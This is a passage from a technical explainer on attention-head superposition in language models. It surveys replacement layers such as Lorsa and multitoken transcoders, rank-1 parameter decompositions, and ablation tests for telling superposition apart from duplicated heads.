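Conversely, spreading can occur even when heads have enough rank. Each head in the example with "keep" needs only a rank-1 query-key matrix, because the conflict comes from the OV circuit. In the follow-up *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, two heads with four or more dimensions each still learned the spread solution rather than a simpler one, although a researcher who worked on it later wrote that they were much less impressed by the work in retrospect. Training language models with the same number of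 heads but different values of d_head would test the rank hypothesis directly. If low rank causes spreading, spreading should decrease as d_head grows.

### Looking for better units in language models

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results from 2025, report several attempts by Anthropic's researchers to find units other than heads. The most ambitious was a replacement layer with many heads, trained to imitate an attention layer. To keep each head simple, they considered a penalty of the form

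[N(W_QK) N(W_OV)]^β, with β between ½ and 1,

where N is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. The exponent encourages the right kind of splitting. Take β = ¾ and singular values of 1. One head that holds four unrelated skip-trigrams costs (4 × 4)^¾ = 8, while four separate heads cost 4, so splitting is cheaper. An induction head that matches four directions and copies four others also costs 8. Splitting it into rank-1 heads would take sixteen of them, one for each combination, and cost 16, so it stays whole.

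Some heads in the replacement layer implemented skip-trigrams or induction, but the results were messy and the team could not solve the training problems. A simpler method, the multitoken transcoder, worked better. It detects features at the source position, moves them with a learned combination of the original heads' attention patterns, and decodes them at the receiving position. In an 18-layer model with 100,000 features per transcoder, many features had clear attention patterns. Induction features, for example, relied mainly on known induction heads.

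When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same error, and its features were harder to interpret. They took this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. The result shows that combinations of patterns are useful. But the unrestricted transcoder is more flexible, so it would have an advantage even if each of the combined heads made sense by itself.

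Because the transcoder uses the original attention patterns, it can't explain them. To explain them, Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild the attention scores from pairs of query and key features, with each pair contributing a rank-1 term. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features didn't help. No version reproduced the patterns accurately with far fewer than d_head active features. They suspected that rank-1 terms are too simple and then tried terms of higher rank.

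*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Lorsa, a replacement layer that learns its own attention patterns. Each Lorsa head reads and writes a single direction through its OV circuit, and only the most active heads contribute at each token. The query-key matrices keep the original d_head, and groups of Lorsa heads share them.

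| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate Lorsa query-key matrices | 96 | 256 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Some Lorsa heads are much more specific than ordinary attention heads. When Llama processes "36 + 62 =", three Lorsa heads fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to last digits from 4 to 6, and one to last digits from 6 to 8, so only 36 fits all three. In Pythia, a Lorsa head that performs induction only for "you" draws almost equally on two of the model's original induction heads.

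The share of units spread over several heads is less certain. He, Wang and colleagues report about 25% in their main text, but a detailed count in an appendix gives about half. The count also depends on Lorsa's design. Each unit writes only one direction, so Lorsa has to split a function such as copying, which needs many directions, among several units even if one original head carries it out.

In a comparison of starting weights, Lorsa left about 11% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained. Fixing its query-key weights to those of the original heads raised this only to 12.4%. Each unit then used the attention pattern of one original head, so most of the reconstruction did not require new patterns. This looks more favourable to heads than the transcoder result, but the two are hard to compare because one fixes the number of active units and the other fixes the error. Lorsa also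 performed much worse when its query-key matrices had fewer dimensions than those of the original heads, which fits the failure of rank-1 pieces.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose the weights instead of the outputs. They write the stacked query matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces. Piece c reads one direction a_c of the residual stream and writes a vector u_c^h into the query of every head h. Key piece e likewise reads b_e and writes w_e^h. Leaving out rotary encoding, each head's matrix becomes

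W_QK^h = Σ_c Σ_e a_c (u_c^h · w_e^h) b_e^T.

All heads share the same directions and differ only in the couplings in the middle. Training searches for pieces such that only a few matter on any given token and the rest can be removed in any combination.

In one layer of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and six heads, removing one query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had strongly attended to them. Removing any other query piece had no visible effect. The heads' OV circuits seemed to read mostly different information, so together they may carry more information from the previous token than one head could.

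The query piece and its partner on the key side matter on more than 96% of tokens, so they act much like the query and key biases that make a rotary head prefer certain distances. The heads may get this preference from a common source and use it differently. Another pair of pieces, which links verbs such as "is" to an earlier "it", acts mainly in one head. The decomposition is also imperfect, because keeping only the pieces it marks as important on each token raises the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training.

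### Telling superposition from duplication

Jermyn and colleagues said they had become more confident that models spread attention features across heads. In 2026, Luger and colleagues, several of whom worked on the earlier study, still suspected this but knew of no confirmed example in a real large language model. They are looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together. The attention to recent tokens found by Bushnaq and colleagues doesn't qualify, because it is visible in each head.

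The strongest evidence that heads are the right unit would be a description of a head that predicts, across a broad sample of text, both its attention and its effect. For a polysemantic head, Luger and colleagues suggest looking for weights for several new heads that each have one of its behaviours and together reproduce its output. Success would mean that the original head is too large a unit, but that each behaviour still fits in one head.

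Removing one head at a time could help identify superposition. If two heads duplicate each other, removing one should weaken the correct answer without favouring a particular wrong one. In the "keep" example, by contrast, removing head 2 makes the layer prefer "mind" after "at" because of how the two heads share the phrases. An intervention that works only on many heads at once, as with the aunt's name in Claude 3.5 Haiku, is not enough to distinguish superposition from duplication, because duplicate heads can also compensate when one of them changes.
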